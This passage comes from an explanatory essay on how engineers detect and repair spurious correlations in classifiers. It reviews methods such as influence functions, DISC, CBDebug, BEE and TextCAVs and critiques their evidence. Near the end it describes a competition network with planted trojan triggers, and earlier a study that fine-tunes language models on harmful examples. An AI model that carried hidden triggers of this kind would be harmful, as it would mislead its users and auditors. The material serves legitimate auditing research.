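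Positive scores can be ambiguous too. Abid and colleagues gradually turned photographs of Granny Smith apples grey, and the score for "greenness" rose as the classifier became less confident. The ImageNet training data contained these apples only in colour, so the result is equally consistent with a degraded picture and with a gap in the training data.

### Counting the concept by class

To tell these faults apart, the engineer counts how many training images of each class show the concept and how many don't. She then looks for one of these patterns:

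| Pattern in the training set | Likely fault | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's share differs greatly between classes | Spurious correlation, if the concept is not part of what makes the label correct | Even out the shares |
| Few images combine this class with this concept | Coverage gap for the combination | Add images of that combination |
| The concept is rare or absent in every class | Coverage gap for the concept | Add images with the concept to every class |
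| There are enough images, but a second reader rejects many labels | Wrong labels | Correct the labels |
| There are enough correctly labeled images, but the concept hides detail | Degraded input | Leave the training set alone and improve the picture |

If the explanation names a missing concept, as with snow in the kitchen, the "combination" is the class without that concept.

One training set can match several rows. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023, *Discover and Cure*). Waterbirds make up about 85% of the birds on water but 1.6% of the birds on land, so class and background are strongly correlated. With only 56 examples, a model also has little data from which to learn what waterbirds look like on land.

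The skin photographs show the same overlap. The whole collection has 7,755 images of the lightest skin, 6,089 of intermediate skin and 2,168 of dark skin. If the training set holds 80% of each group, allergic contact dermatitis makes up about 4.2% of its light-skin images, 2.8% of the intermediate ones and 1.4% of the dark ones. Dark skin is therefore rare in the training data and is also statistical evidence against this diagnosis. The side views are simpler because they never appear in training and so cannot be correlated with a label there, which leaves only the coverage gap.

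Blur can fall under either of the last two faults, depending on whether the photograph still contains enough information. Training on more blurred photographs may help if a dermatologist can diagnose the condition from the blurred photograph, but otherwise only a better photograph will help.

The engineer also has to count the right concept. Wu and colleagues' method gave "stripes" some of its highest scores on a set of skin-lesion photographs. The concept bank had none for rulers, which doctors often photograph beside a lesion, and "stripes" apparently stood for the ruler markings. Counting striped lesions would have missed the correlation. Before counting, she should look at the training images that score highest on the concept to see what they have in common.

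### Sorting the training images

Marking every training image by hand is slow, so *Spuriosity Rankings* instead sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show the class's spurious cues. The method starts with the numbers in a network's second-to-last layer that contribute most to a class. People look at the five images of the class that activate each number most, along with heat maps, and decide whether the number responds to the object or to something incidental. Flowers, for example, are part of the object for "daisy" but incidental for "monarch butterfly".

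For an image x of class c, the score is the average over the incidental numbers of

(r(x) − μ) / σ,

where r(x) is the activation and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. If otter photographs average 1.2 on a "water" number with a standard deviation of 0.4, an otter with an activation of 2.0 scores 2. The engineer can then inspect the top and bottom of the list and concentrate her hand counts where rare combinations are likely to be.

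The paper applied this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 pairs of a class and an incidental feature, spread over 357 classes. It then compared the accuracy of 89 models on images from the two ends of the rankings. For every model, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on images without the incidental features. The gaps were largest in much the same classes for different models, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method. However, images without these features may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

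The ranking can also reveal wrong labels. In some classes, models did worse when the cue was present. Many of the top-ranked images for those classes had the wrong label or contained several objects.

The paper repairs a model by retraining only its last layer on the low-ranked images, which closes the gaps with little loss of accuracy. When this works, the embedding must already have contained enough information to recognise an otter on land. This suggests that the error came from a correlation in the last layer's weights, rather than from training data with so few otters on land that the network never learned what they look like there.

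### Influential training images

Influence functions approach the question from the error instead of the concept. They estimate how an output would change if one training image counted slightly more in training. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it, the influence of a training image z on an output φ is

−∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the penalty on z changes with each weight of the network, and ∇φ does the same for the output. The Hessian H describes how the gradient of the training penalty changes as the weights change. Multiplying one image's gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how much that image would change the weights.

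Suppose a classifier has only one weight, which multiplies the amount of snow to give the lead of "dog" over "cat". The kitchen dog has a snow value of −0.4, so ∇φ is −0.4. A training dog with a snow value of 1.5 gets a probability of 0.8 for "dog", so ∇L is −(1 − 0.8) × 1.5 = −0.3. If H is 0.5, the influence is −(−0.4) × 2 × (−0.3) = −0.24. Giving the snowy dog more weight in training would therefore make the kitchen dog less likely to be classified as a dog, even though both images have the correct label.

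Any one image has a tiny effect. In a training set of 2,000, removing this snowy dog would raise the kitchen dog's lead by about 0.24/2,000, or 0.00012. Removing 900 like it would raise the lead by about 0.11, if the estimate still held for so large a change. A correlation is a property of many images, so the engineer should add up the influences for each combination of class and concept. Looking only at the ten most influential images could easily mislead her. Kowal and colleagues cite work on image models in which highly influential examples were often outliers.

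Their own method, Concept Influence, replaces the output φ with the activation of a concept, v · b(x), where v is a concept vector. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign needed for a positive influence to mean more of the concept.) They tested it only on language models. They fine-tuned two models on four sets of examples, including bad medical advice and insecure code, in which half the examples were harmful. They then removed the examples with the highest influence on a trait such as "evil", retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence was the best of four methods on all four sets.

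An image classifier needs a different φ. In those language models, the activation of the "evil" direction was a reasonable stand-in for the unwanted behaviour. In an image network, the fault is using snow as evidence for "dog", not detecting snow. When engineers train only the last layer, as in Abid and colleagues' twenty animal classifiers, the activation of "snow" also doesn't depend on the trained weights, so every training image would have zero influence on it. A better φ is the change in the dog logit for a small step along the snow vector. The formula allows this, but the experiments did not test it.

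Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples. A shortcut that computes the dot product of each example's embedding and the concept vector took 57 seconds and often worked about as well as ordinary influence functions. For images, with snow as the concept, the shortcut amounts to sorting the training set by how much snow each image contains.

### Changing the counts and retraining

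An engineer can only suspect a fault from counts and influences. To test the suspicion, she changes the suspected counts and retrains the classifier. The invented training set with snowy dogs had both a correlation and a gap, and she can test them separately with four versions of the set. Each version has 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, and each of the last three replaces 850 images. The accuracies are also invented.

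| Version | Dogs with / without snow | Cats with / without snow | Accuracy on new dogs without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 / 100 | 50 / 950 | 55% |
| Random replacement | 900 / 100 | 50 / 950 | 56% |
| Correlation removed | 900 / 100 | 900 / 100 | 74% |
| Correlation removed and gap filled | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 87% |

The second version replaces 850 images with new ones that have the same mix of classes and snow. New photographs alone account for one point of the improvement. In the third version, snow no longer helps tell dogs from cats, but there are still only 100 dogs without snow. The rise from 56% to 74% is therefore evidence that the correlation caused errors. The further rise to 87% is evidence that the classifier had also seen too few dogs without snow.

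The total stays at 2,000 because more training images usually improve a classifier regardless of what they show. If the engineer generates the replacement images or gets them from a new photographer, the random replacements must come from the same source. She should also measure accuracy on cats without snow, because the third version has far fewer of them, and a classifier that predicts "dog" more often would become more accurate on dogs but less accurate on cats.

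Training the same network twice on the same images can give different results, because it starts from random weights and sees the images in a random order. With only one classifier of each kind, the engineer could not tell whether the repair worked or the difference was chance. She therefore trains each version several times with different random seeds and counts how many classifiers get the kitchen photograph wrong. Suppose eight of ten classifiers trained on the random replacement get it wrong, compared with two of ten trained after she removes the correlation. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 43.

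### A complete run on text

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this whole sequence, from counting to measuring reliance to retraining, to text classifiers. The classifiers' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes suspicious patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Running the programs on 5,000 examples gives exact counts for every pattern and label. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, checks each association between a pattern and a label, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings. Each pattern must pass again on examples held back from the first test.

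The second stage tests the trained classifier on examples that contain the pattern but have a different true label from the one associated with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these, the pattern goes on to the causal test. In that test, a language model edits sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between them. The short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by at least a set minimum and the drop is statistically significant.

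The strength of an association was a poor predictor of whether a model relied on it. For example, the odds of one label were ten times higher (an odds ratio of 10) when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". But the test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the models using groups defined by the confirmed patterns and tested them on HANS, a test set in which words shared between the sentences are a misleading cue. The best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On film reviews, where no pattern had passed the causal test, retraining with the unused patterns left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1%. This is consistent with those correlations having caused no errors, although ordinary accuracy would hardly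 reveal a small effect.

It is less clear that the causal test improved the repair. On a set of online comments, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the nine patterns that passed a stricter test and 70.7% with all ten. The nine-pattern results varied by about two points between random seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

An engineer can follow these steps in the same order with images, but less precisely. A program can tell with certainty whether a sentence contains "never", but deciding whether a photograph contains snow takes a person or an imperfect probe. Even in text, the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

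### Adding the suspected concept, or a random one

Wu and colleagues' method, DISC, looks for spurious concepts and repairs the training data in the same run. It sorts the training images of each class into a few clusters and combines clusters from different classes into groups. For each concept in a bank, it then calculates how strongly training on each group would link the concept to a class. It treats a concept as suspicious if the strength of this link varies a lot between groups. For example, a bed helps to predict "cat" in indoor photographs but not in outdoor ones, while the shape of a cat helps in both.

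To break the correlation, DISC blends pictures of beds, made by an image generator, into photographs of dogs. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the two images, and the label remains "dog". Throughout training, DISC re-estimates which concepts are spurious, because weakening one correlation can strengthen another.

Wu and colleagues also blended in concepts at random, which is the kind of control a retraining test needs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two datasets. For skin lesions it gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

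| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Skin lesions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 62.1% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary, with standard image alterations | 76.4% | 65.7% | 38.9% |
| Random concepts blended in | 85.9% | 64.5% | 49.3% |
| Suspicious concepts blended in (DISC) | 88.7% | 72.6–73.5% | 55.1% |

On Waterbirds, blending in the suspicious concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points, from 63.7% to 88.7%, while blending in random concepts raised it by 22 points. A 25-point rise after blending in bamboo, for example, would not show that bamboo had caused the errors, because most of the improvement would probably have occurred without it.

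Several things can produce such a gain. Blending in any second picture makes it harder for a network to memorise backgrounds. Wu and colleagues also gave the rare groups in Waterbirds more weight, and this alone brought ordinary training to 76.2%. Some of the random concepts were also relevant, since the bank for Waterbirds was limited to colours, textures and natural features, and about a third of these were things like forests, lakes and beaches.

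On MetaShift, the choice of concept mattered much more. Using random concepts gained 2.4 points over ordinary training, while DISC gained at least 10.5. This supports DISC's diagnosis that beds and similar household concepts caused the errors. On skin lesions, DISC raised the AUROC by 19 points, but only to 55.1%, and guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training does worse than guessing because the test set reverses the correlations in the training set.

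DISC also needs the training data to contain some exceptions to the correlation. Wu and colleagues point out that if every cat in the training set were on a bed, no calculation could establish whether the cat or the bed was the real basis for the label, and a person would have to decide.

### Generating images from people's descriptions

In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, Chai, Qi and colleagues have people choose the concepts. Their method, AACA, shows crowd workers heat maps of a classifier's predictions. For each image, the workers name a "confounded" concept that misled the classifier and a "valid" one that it should have used. In one example, the classifier mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the valid concept was a camera. An image generator then draws art studios containing cameras. The method selects the generated images that least resemble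 the confounded concepts and that the classifier is most uncertain about, adds them to the training data, and retrains the classifier.

Chai and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of indoor scene, using workers' descriptions of 240 images. They compared the method with other ways of adding the same number of images, so the size of the training set can't explain differences in the results. The original classifier's accuracy was 86.75%.

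| Source of the added images | 500 added | 1,000 added | 1,500 added | 2,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing images, chosen at random | 86.92% | 84.39% | 85.72% | 84.66% |
| Existing images, chosen by active learning | 87.68% | 87.32% | 88.08% | 87.94% |
| Generated from GPT-4's concepts | 86.91% | 86.56% | 87.42% | 87.21% |
| AACA without selection | 86.91% | 87.57% | 86.44% | 85.25% |
| AACA with selection | 87.36% | 88.52% | 89.92% | 89.04% |

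Active learning picks the images that are most informative for the current model, usually those with uncertain predictions. AACA beat active learning by 1.8 points with 1,500 images but did slightly worse with 500.

Much of AACA's gain seems to come from the selection step. Without it, 1,500 images generated from the workers' concepts made the classifier slightly worse. Elsewhere the paper gives an accuracy of 87.58% for what appears to be the same test, which would be a small improvement. A useful control would be to apply the same selection to images generated without the workers' concepts. If accuracy still rose to nearly 90%, the concepts would have mattered little.

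The added images changed the training data as intended. Chai and colleagues used an object detector to compare how often common objects appeared in the training and validation images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.153 to 0.084. But the images they gave the workers came from the validation set, so part of the improvement may reflect a closer fit to that set. They also report only overall accuracy, without showing how much it varied across random seeds. To test whether leather bags had caused errors, they would have needed to compare errors on images of art studios with and without leather bags, before and after the repair.

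### Removing a concept and retraining

In a concept bottleneck model, an engineer can delete a concept from the list. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied whether this is enough. Six people looked through the concepts of two kinds of bottleneck model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM, and marked those that seemed spurious. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by patches of training images, while Post-hoc CBM uses about 10 to 30 concepts described in words.

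Enouen and Galhotra then retrained the models with a method called CBDebug. It uses the model's own concept estimates to find which training images contain the marked concepts. To weight the images, it copies the data and shuffles the copy's labels, which breaks any link between concept and label. It then trains a small classifier to tell real concept-label pairs from shuffled ones. Each image gets a weight of η/(1 − η), where η is the estimated probability that its pair came from the shuffled copy.

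For example, if background and label were unrelated in the Waterbirds training set, about 825 of its 4,795 birds would be waterbirds on land, but only 56 are. Each of those 56 should therefore get a weight of about 825/56, or 15, while a landbird on land gets 0.8. The method also blends unwanted concepts into the images with low weights, much as DISC does.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over the six users' sessions (over three seeds for the original model).

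| Version | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 73.9% ± 15.0 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 84.4% ± 2.7 |
| Removed, then retraining with weights only | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 87.3% ± 1.8 |
| CBDebug | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 89.3% ± 1.3 |

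Removing concepts made Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because it had few others to use. Ordinary retraining helped little because the training data still contained the correlation. After users removed background concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest", the retrained model gave high weights to "water" and "bamboo" instead. So if deleting a concept doesn't improve a model, that concept may still have been causing errors, because the model may now be using a similar one in its place. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described parts of birds.

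The version with weights only is the most informative about the fault because it weakens the correlation while keeping the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. For Post-hoc CBM, worst-group accuracy was 33.2% with ordinary retraining and 55.6% with weights only, which suggests that the correlation did more damage than the shortage of these images. However, this model builds on CLIP, which had learned from many other images, so 56 examples may have been enough for it. For PIP-Net, the gain from weights alone is too small to show which problem did more damage.

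The standard deviation for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds is 16 points, so a session could look like a great success or a failure depending on the user. Enouen and Galhotra advise caution about the size of the effects. They also did not test marking the same number of concepts at random, and DISC's results on Waterbirds suggest that random marking could produce a good part of the gain.

### Without access to the training data

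Abid and colleagues' method can raise a suspicion of bias in training data without needing the data, though they say it can detect such biases. In both of their main medical cases, they confirmed the fault from what they knew about the training set, namely the numbers of skin photographs and the absence of side views. An engineer with only the classifier could not have told from the scores which fault it had.

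She can first ask the supplier for the counts, which a hospital may be able to share even if it can't share the images. If the classifier was trained on a public collection, she can do the counting herself. She can also train her own classifier on that collection and see whether it makes the same errors, since models trained on the same images often do poorly on the same classes.

If neither is possible, she can collect a small test set that covers every combination of class and concept. Adding a spurious concept to images of other classes should push many of them into one particular class, and the spurious score measures this effect. A concept that the training set lacked is more likely to lower accuracy in many classes without favouring one. If the picture is degraded, people also struggle to classify it, and the network correctly labels a sharper photograph of the same patient. These patterns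 are only clues, because a network can also respond to an unfamiliar concept by always giving the same answer.

She can also continue training a copy of the classifier on a few hundred new images. For the skin classifier, she would train one copy on photographs of dermatitis on dark skin and another on the same number of photographs, from the same clinic, of dermatitis on lighter skin. If only the first copy improves on dark skin, she has found a repair. This result doesn't prove that the original training set had too few photographs of dermatitis on dark skin, because extra examples can also outweigh a correlation or wrong labels in that set.

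## Detecting a correlation that nobody suspected

The engineer could edit photographs, count images and retrain the classifier because she already suspected snow. Other faults are harder to guess. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Ordinary test accuracy can hide this rule, just as it can hide the snow rule. Someone who hadn't noticed the tags would have no reason to make a concept vector for them.

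### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a fault of this kind. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. The images were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They used the spurious score to confirm that the faulty networks relied on the signal and that normal networks did not.

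Adebayo and colleagues examined TCAV scores, rankings of the training images by influence, and heat maps from four methods. The table shows their three measures and the results for heat maps on the hand X-rays. Each number is the similarity between two maps. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Situation | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
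| Known signal, in images that contain it | The faulty network's map and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal, in images without it | The faulty network's map and a normal network's map | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm, in images that contain the signal | The faulty network's map and a normal network's map | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high number is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The maps were fairly good at marking a tag but not a blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag for normal networks, which did not rely on it.

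Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag. By their own scale, though, three of the four methods showed only weak similarity for the tag (0.35–0.39), so the two networks' maps did differ. But an analyst rarely has a normal network for comparison, and two normal networks trained from different random starts might also produce different maps. Even a clear difference would not lead her to look for a tag that appears in none of her images.

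For TCAV on the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones, which doctors inspect to judge a child's age. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks, so an analyst who tested only wrists and finger joints would have had no warning. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it fits how TCAV works, since it tests each concept separately. When Adebayo and colleagues also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, they detected the network's reliance on it, but they could not detect reliance on blur even when they tested for it.

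The paper also says TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps. This seems inconsistent with its table, which reports no significant difference between normal and faulty networks on the false-alarm measure. By the paper's definition, similar results on this measure make a false alarm more likely.

Influence rankings could even make the faulty networks look sound. One common check is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. The faulty networks did better on this check because images with the same tag also had the same label.

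An algorithm that finds concepts by itself may still miss an unsuspected correlation. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it separated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

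| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, with a median answer of 2. Without a warning, each of the three explanations lowered its median from 4 to 3. These differences were statistically significant, but a 3 is a neutral answer that would not stop a hospital from using the network. The influential images also lowered the normal network's median to 3, so they made people warier of both networks.

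Differences of one point also need caution, because people who had the warning but no explanation gave the faulty network a higher median rating than the normal one. The study measured willingness to recommend a classifier, so a low rating does not show that someone had identified the tag.

### When "snow" is missing from the concept bank

Abid and colleagues ran a different test of an unsuspected concept. For each of their twenty animal classifiers, they removed the planted concept from the bank and explained 50 errors with the concepts that remained. They then averaged the rankings. Here are five of the twenty lists:

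| Planted concept, removed from the bank | Five highest-ranked concepts |
|---|---|
| Cat, bed | Cat, pillow, inside arm, headboard, back pillow |
| Dog, car | Bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
| Bear, chair | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Dog, snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Elephant, building | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues are generous in saying that the program hints at the missing concept in almost all of the cases. In about half of them, the list includes part of the missing concept or something very similar, such as a headboard when the missing concept is a bed. Most of the other lists suggest only a setting. Food, candlesticks and plates point to a dining room, but an engineer would still have to work out that the chairs mattered. The list for elephants is almost no help.

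For the snow classifier, three of the five hints concern vehicles. An engineer could easily think that the dogs in its training images had appeared with cars, especially since the classifier that did have that fault also produced "headlight". "Mountain" is the best clue, but it also appears in four other lists, all for classifiers with planted water or sand. "Dog" or "muzzle" appears in seven of the nine lists for dogs.

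The hints are more useful for choosing which photographs to look at. If the engineer sorts the correctly classified dog photographs by the "mountain" vector, many at the top will probably show snow, and she may notice it. She can then add a green mountain to one copy of a misclassified photograph and a snowy field to another. But she has to know to check the list of concepts this way, and nothing in the list indicates that the right concept is missing.

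Abid and colleagues also knew the answers when they judged the hints. A stricter test would give the lists to people who did not know the answers and count how many guessed "snow". It would also include lists from the control model, because "inside arm" came up for five of the seven cat classifiers and may be a common result for cats. Abid and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### Reading correlations from the classifier's weights

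Methods that start from errors, such as LADDER and CB-SLICE, need test images that break the correlation. If every available dog photograph shows snow, relying on snow to identify dogs may cause no errors. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues propose BEE in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. BEE analyzes the trained weights instead of errors, and requires the training images and a joint image-text model such as CLIP.

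1. BEE puts a single linear layer on top of CLIP's embeddings. Each class starts with the embedding of its own name as its weights.
2. It trains this layer on the labelled images. The weights for "dog" move away from the word "dog" towards whatever helps to recognise the training dogs, which may include snow.
3. A captioning program describes the training images, and another program extracts keywords. A language model and a dictionary of word relations remove keywords that describe one of the classes.
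4. BEE scores each remaining keyword for each class and keeps those above an automatic cut-off.

If w_k is the list of weights for class k and m is the embedding of a keyword, the score is

w_k · m − min_j (w_j · m),

where the minimum runs over all classes. Suppose the dot product with "snow" is 0.31 for dog, 0.22 for bear and 0.08 for cat. The score of snow for "dog" is then 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23. Subtracting the lowest value removes keywords that resemble every class equally.

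BEE is based on the idea that training changes the weights, but its score uses only the final ones. CLIP's embeddings of "fire truck" and "firemen" were probably similar before any training, so a high score could partly come from CLIP. Subtracting the score computed with the starting weights would show what training added. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate the two sources.

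To test the correlations that BEE found in ImageNet, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of an animal by itself and 1,000 of the same animal with the suspicious concept. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts and contained no object from the class that the concept was supposed to suggest.

| Animal and added concept | Correctly classified, without / with the concept | Predicted as the suggested class, with the concept |
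|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firemen | 100.0% / 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp | 99.8% / 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog, newspaper | 47.5% / 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |

Few people would have thought to test whether firemen in a picture affect the recognition of peafowl. The correlation also affected networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised every peafowl in pictures without firemen, but only 30.1% in pictures with them. In a small test with another image generator, adding firemen reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, and every error was "fire truck". Firemen lowered accuracy with both generators, but the size of the drop depended on the pictures.

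The other two results are less clear. About 52% of the images with shrimp received a label that was neither the dog nor the lobster. Adding a plate of food or a man in a chair gives the network a second subject to classify, which can lower accuracy without any spurious correlation. A control with soup in place of shrimp would help separate these effects. The three examples also come from much longer lists, so they do not show how many of BEE's other findings would fail such a test.

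Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE's concepts with random ones in a repair experiment. They removed every counterexample from the training data, such as waterbirds on land, then trained the linear layer with a penalty that made each concept in the set equally similar to all classes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary training, 46.6% with random concepts and 57.9% with BEE's concepts, so most of the gain came from choosing the right concepts. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 9.6%, 9.4% and 10.4%, hardly any improvement.

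BEE can find only what a caption mentions. A captioning program may describe firemen, but it will often leave out a small hospital tag or a slight blur. Because the layer that BEE examines is not the engineer's own classifier, she would have to test the finding on that classifier, preferably by editing real photographs.

### Concepts that matter by being absent

A network can also use the absence of a concept as evidence for a class. Suppose the cat output is 2 × fur − 1.5 × snow. For a picture with a fur value of 1, the output is 2 without snow and 0.5 with a snow value of 1. A heat map of the kitchen dog can highlight the fur, but not the absence of snow, which also favors the prediction "cat".

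In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. They change two standard tools to find such cases. First, they compute the heat map for "cat" on images of other classes, where snow can appear and receive a negative value. Second, they search a collection of images for the patches that lower an output most, instead of the usual search for those that raise it. This second search doesn't require anyone to name a concept beforehand, so it can reveal one that the analyst never thought of.

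Hesse and colleagues tested the patches on networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with one of the least activating patches. In VGG19, an older network, the corresponding averages were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Some drop was likely, because the patches had been chosen for their low activation. But random patches lowered activation much less, which shows that pasting in a square was not enough to cause the full drop.

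A neuron that responds to the absence of a feature is not necessarily faulty. Several neurons that responded to one dog breed were suppressed by features of a similar breed, which is a sensible way to tell the two apart.

In an experiment on skin lesions, Hesse and colleagues put a colourful patch in every benign training image and in none of the malignant ones. An existing repair method penalises a network during training if the heat map for the correct class highlights the patch. They extended it to also penalise the network if the heat map for "malignant" highlights the patch in a benign image.

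| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no repair | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the "benign" map | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both maps | 74% | 88% | 43% |

After the first repair, the heat map for "benign" showed little sign of the patch. The network apparently no longer used the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used its absence as evidence for "malignant". An auditor who looked only at that map could have approved a network that misclassified 83% of malignant lesions with a patch.

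The last column shows that adding a patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% after Hesse and colleagues' repair, which is worse than guessing between two classes. This contradicts their conclusion that the repair successfully removes the bias. They based that conclusion on average accuracy without patches, which reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

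With two classes, an auditor can avoid part of the problem by explaining the difference between their logits, here benign minus malignant. A patch that lowers the malignant logit raises this difference as much as a patch that raises the benign logit by the same amount.

### Can people find faults with these tools?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied errors that nobody had introduced on purpose. They trained an object detector on everyday photographs and used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to search for error slices. Fifteen people looked at the groups of images these programs produced and described where they thought the detector did badly. As a baseline, the participants also looked at random samples of the detector's errors.

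The researchers then checked all 180 hypotheses on new samples of up to 40 matching images. A hypothesis counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on these images was more than a set margin below its accuracy for the whole class. With a margin of 20 percentage points, for example, "stop signs in snow" would be correct if the detector found 70% of all stop signs but 45% of the snowy ones.

People formed correct hypotheses more often with the two programs than with random errors, but different people often described the same group differently. The number of images in a group that matched a description was not significantly associated with whether the hypothesis was correct. For example, 20 misclassified stop signs in a group may all show snow even if the detector finds most snowy stop signs, because the group contains only errors. The study therefore supports checking every hypothesis on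 new images, including hypotheses that seem obvious.

More recent user studies do not test whether people can find a fault they have no reason to suspect. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 online workers how well its generated pictures matched what a classifier attended to. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had people look for spurious concepts, but their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow. They also told participants that the list for one of the two models included some potentially spurious candidates. Their participants were in a similar position to the group that received a warning in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

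### A competition with secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a blind audit. The organisers trained an ImageNet network with trojans, planted faults that make a particular feature trigger a wrong class, and kept four of the triggers secret. A spoon, for instance, could make the network predict "lawn mower".

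Five teams tried to guess the four triggers using their own tools. Two teams got all four right, two got three, and one got only the spoon. The total of 15 correct answers out of 20 is impressive because the triggers were fairly weak, with success rates between 18% and 40%.

One of the two winning methods, TextCAVs, makes concept vectors from words. It learns a linear conversion from CLIP's embeddings to those of the audited network, so it can produce a vector for "carrot" without any pictures of carrots. It then computes TCAV's derivative for a long list of words, both in the audited network and in an ImageNet network without trojans. The words whose derivatives differ most between the two networks are flagged as possible trojan triggers.

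Comparison with a clean network removes words that normally go with the class, which would otherwise crowd the list. It can also hide a fault that both networks share. If both learned from ImageNet that firemen indicate a fire truck, the difference would be near zero. The comparison is therefore useful only if the clean network lacks the fault in question, and an engineer with a downloaded classifier may not have such a network.

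The teams also had more information than a real auditor would have. They knew that there were four faults, which class each one produced, and that each trigger was a natural object. Because every team had to give one answer for each fault, the competition did not measure how often a tool reports a fault in a network that has none.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, notes that networks tend to learn trojans particularly strongly. Accidental correlations may therefore be harder to find. In the paper's test, 100 people per method tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture were still hard to identify in the later competition. Adebayo and colleagues had the same difficulty with blur.

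### What an auditor should ask for

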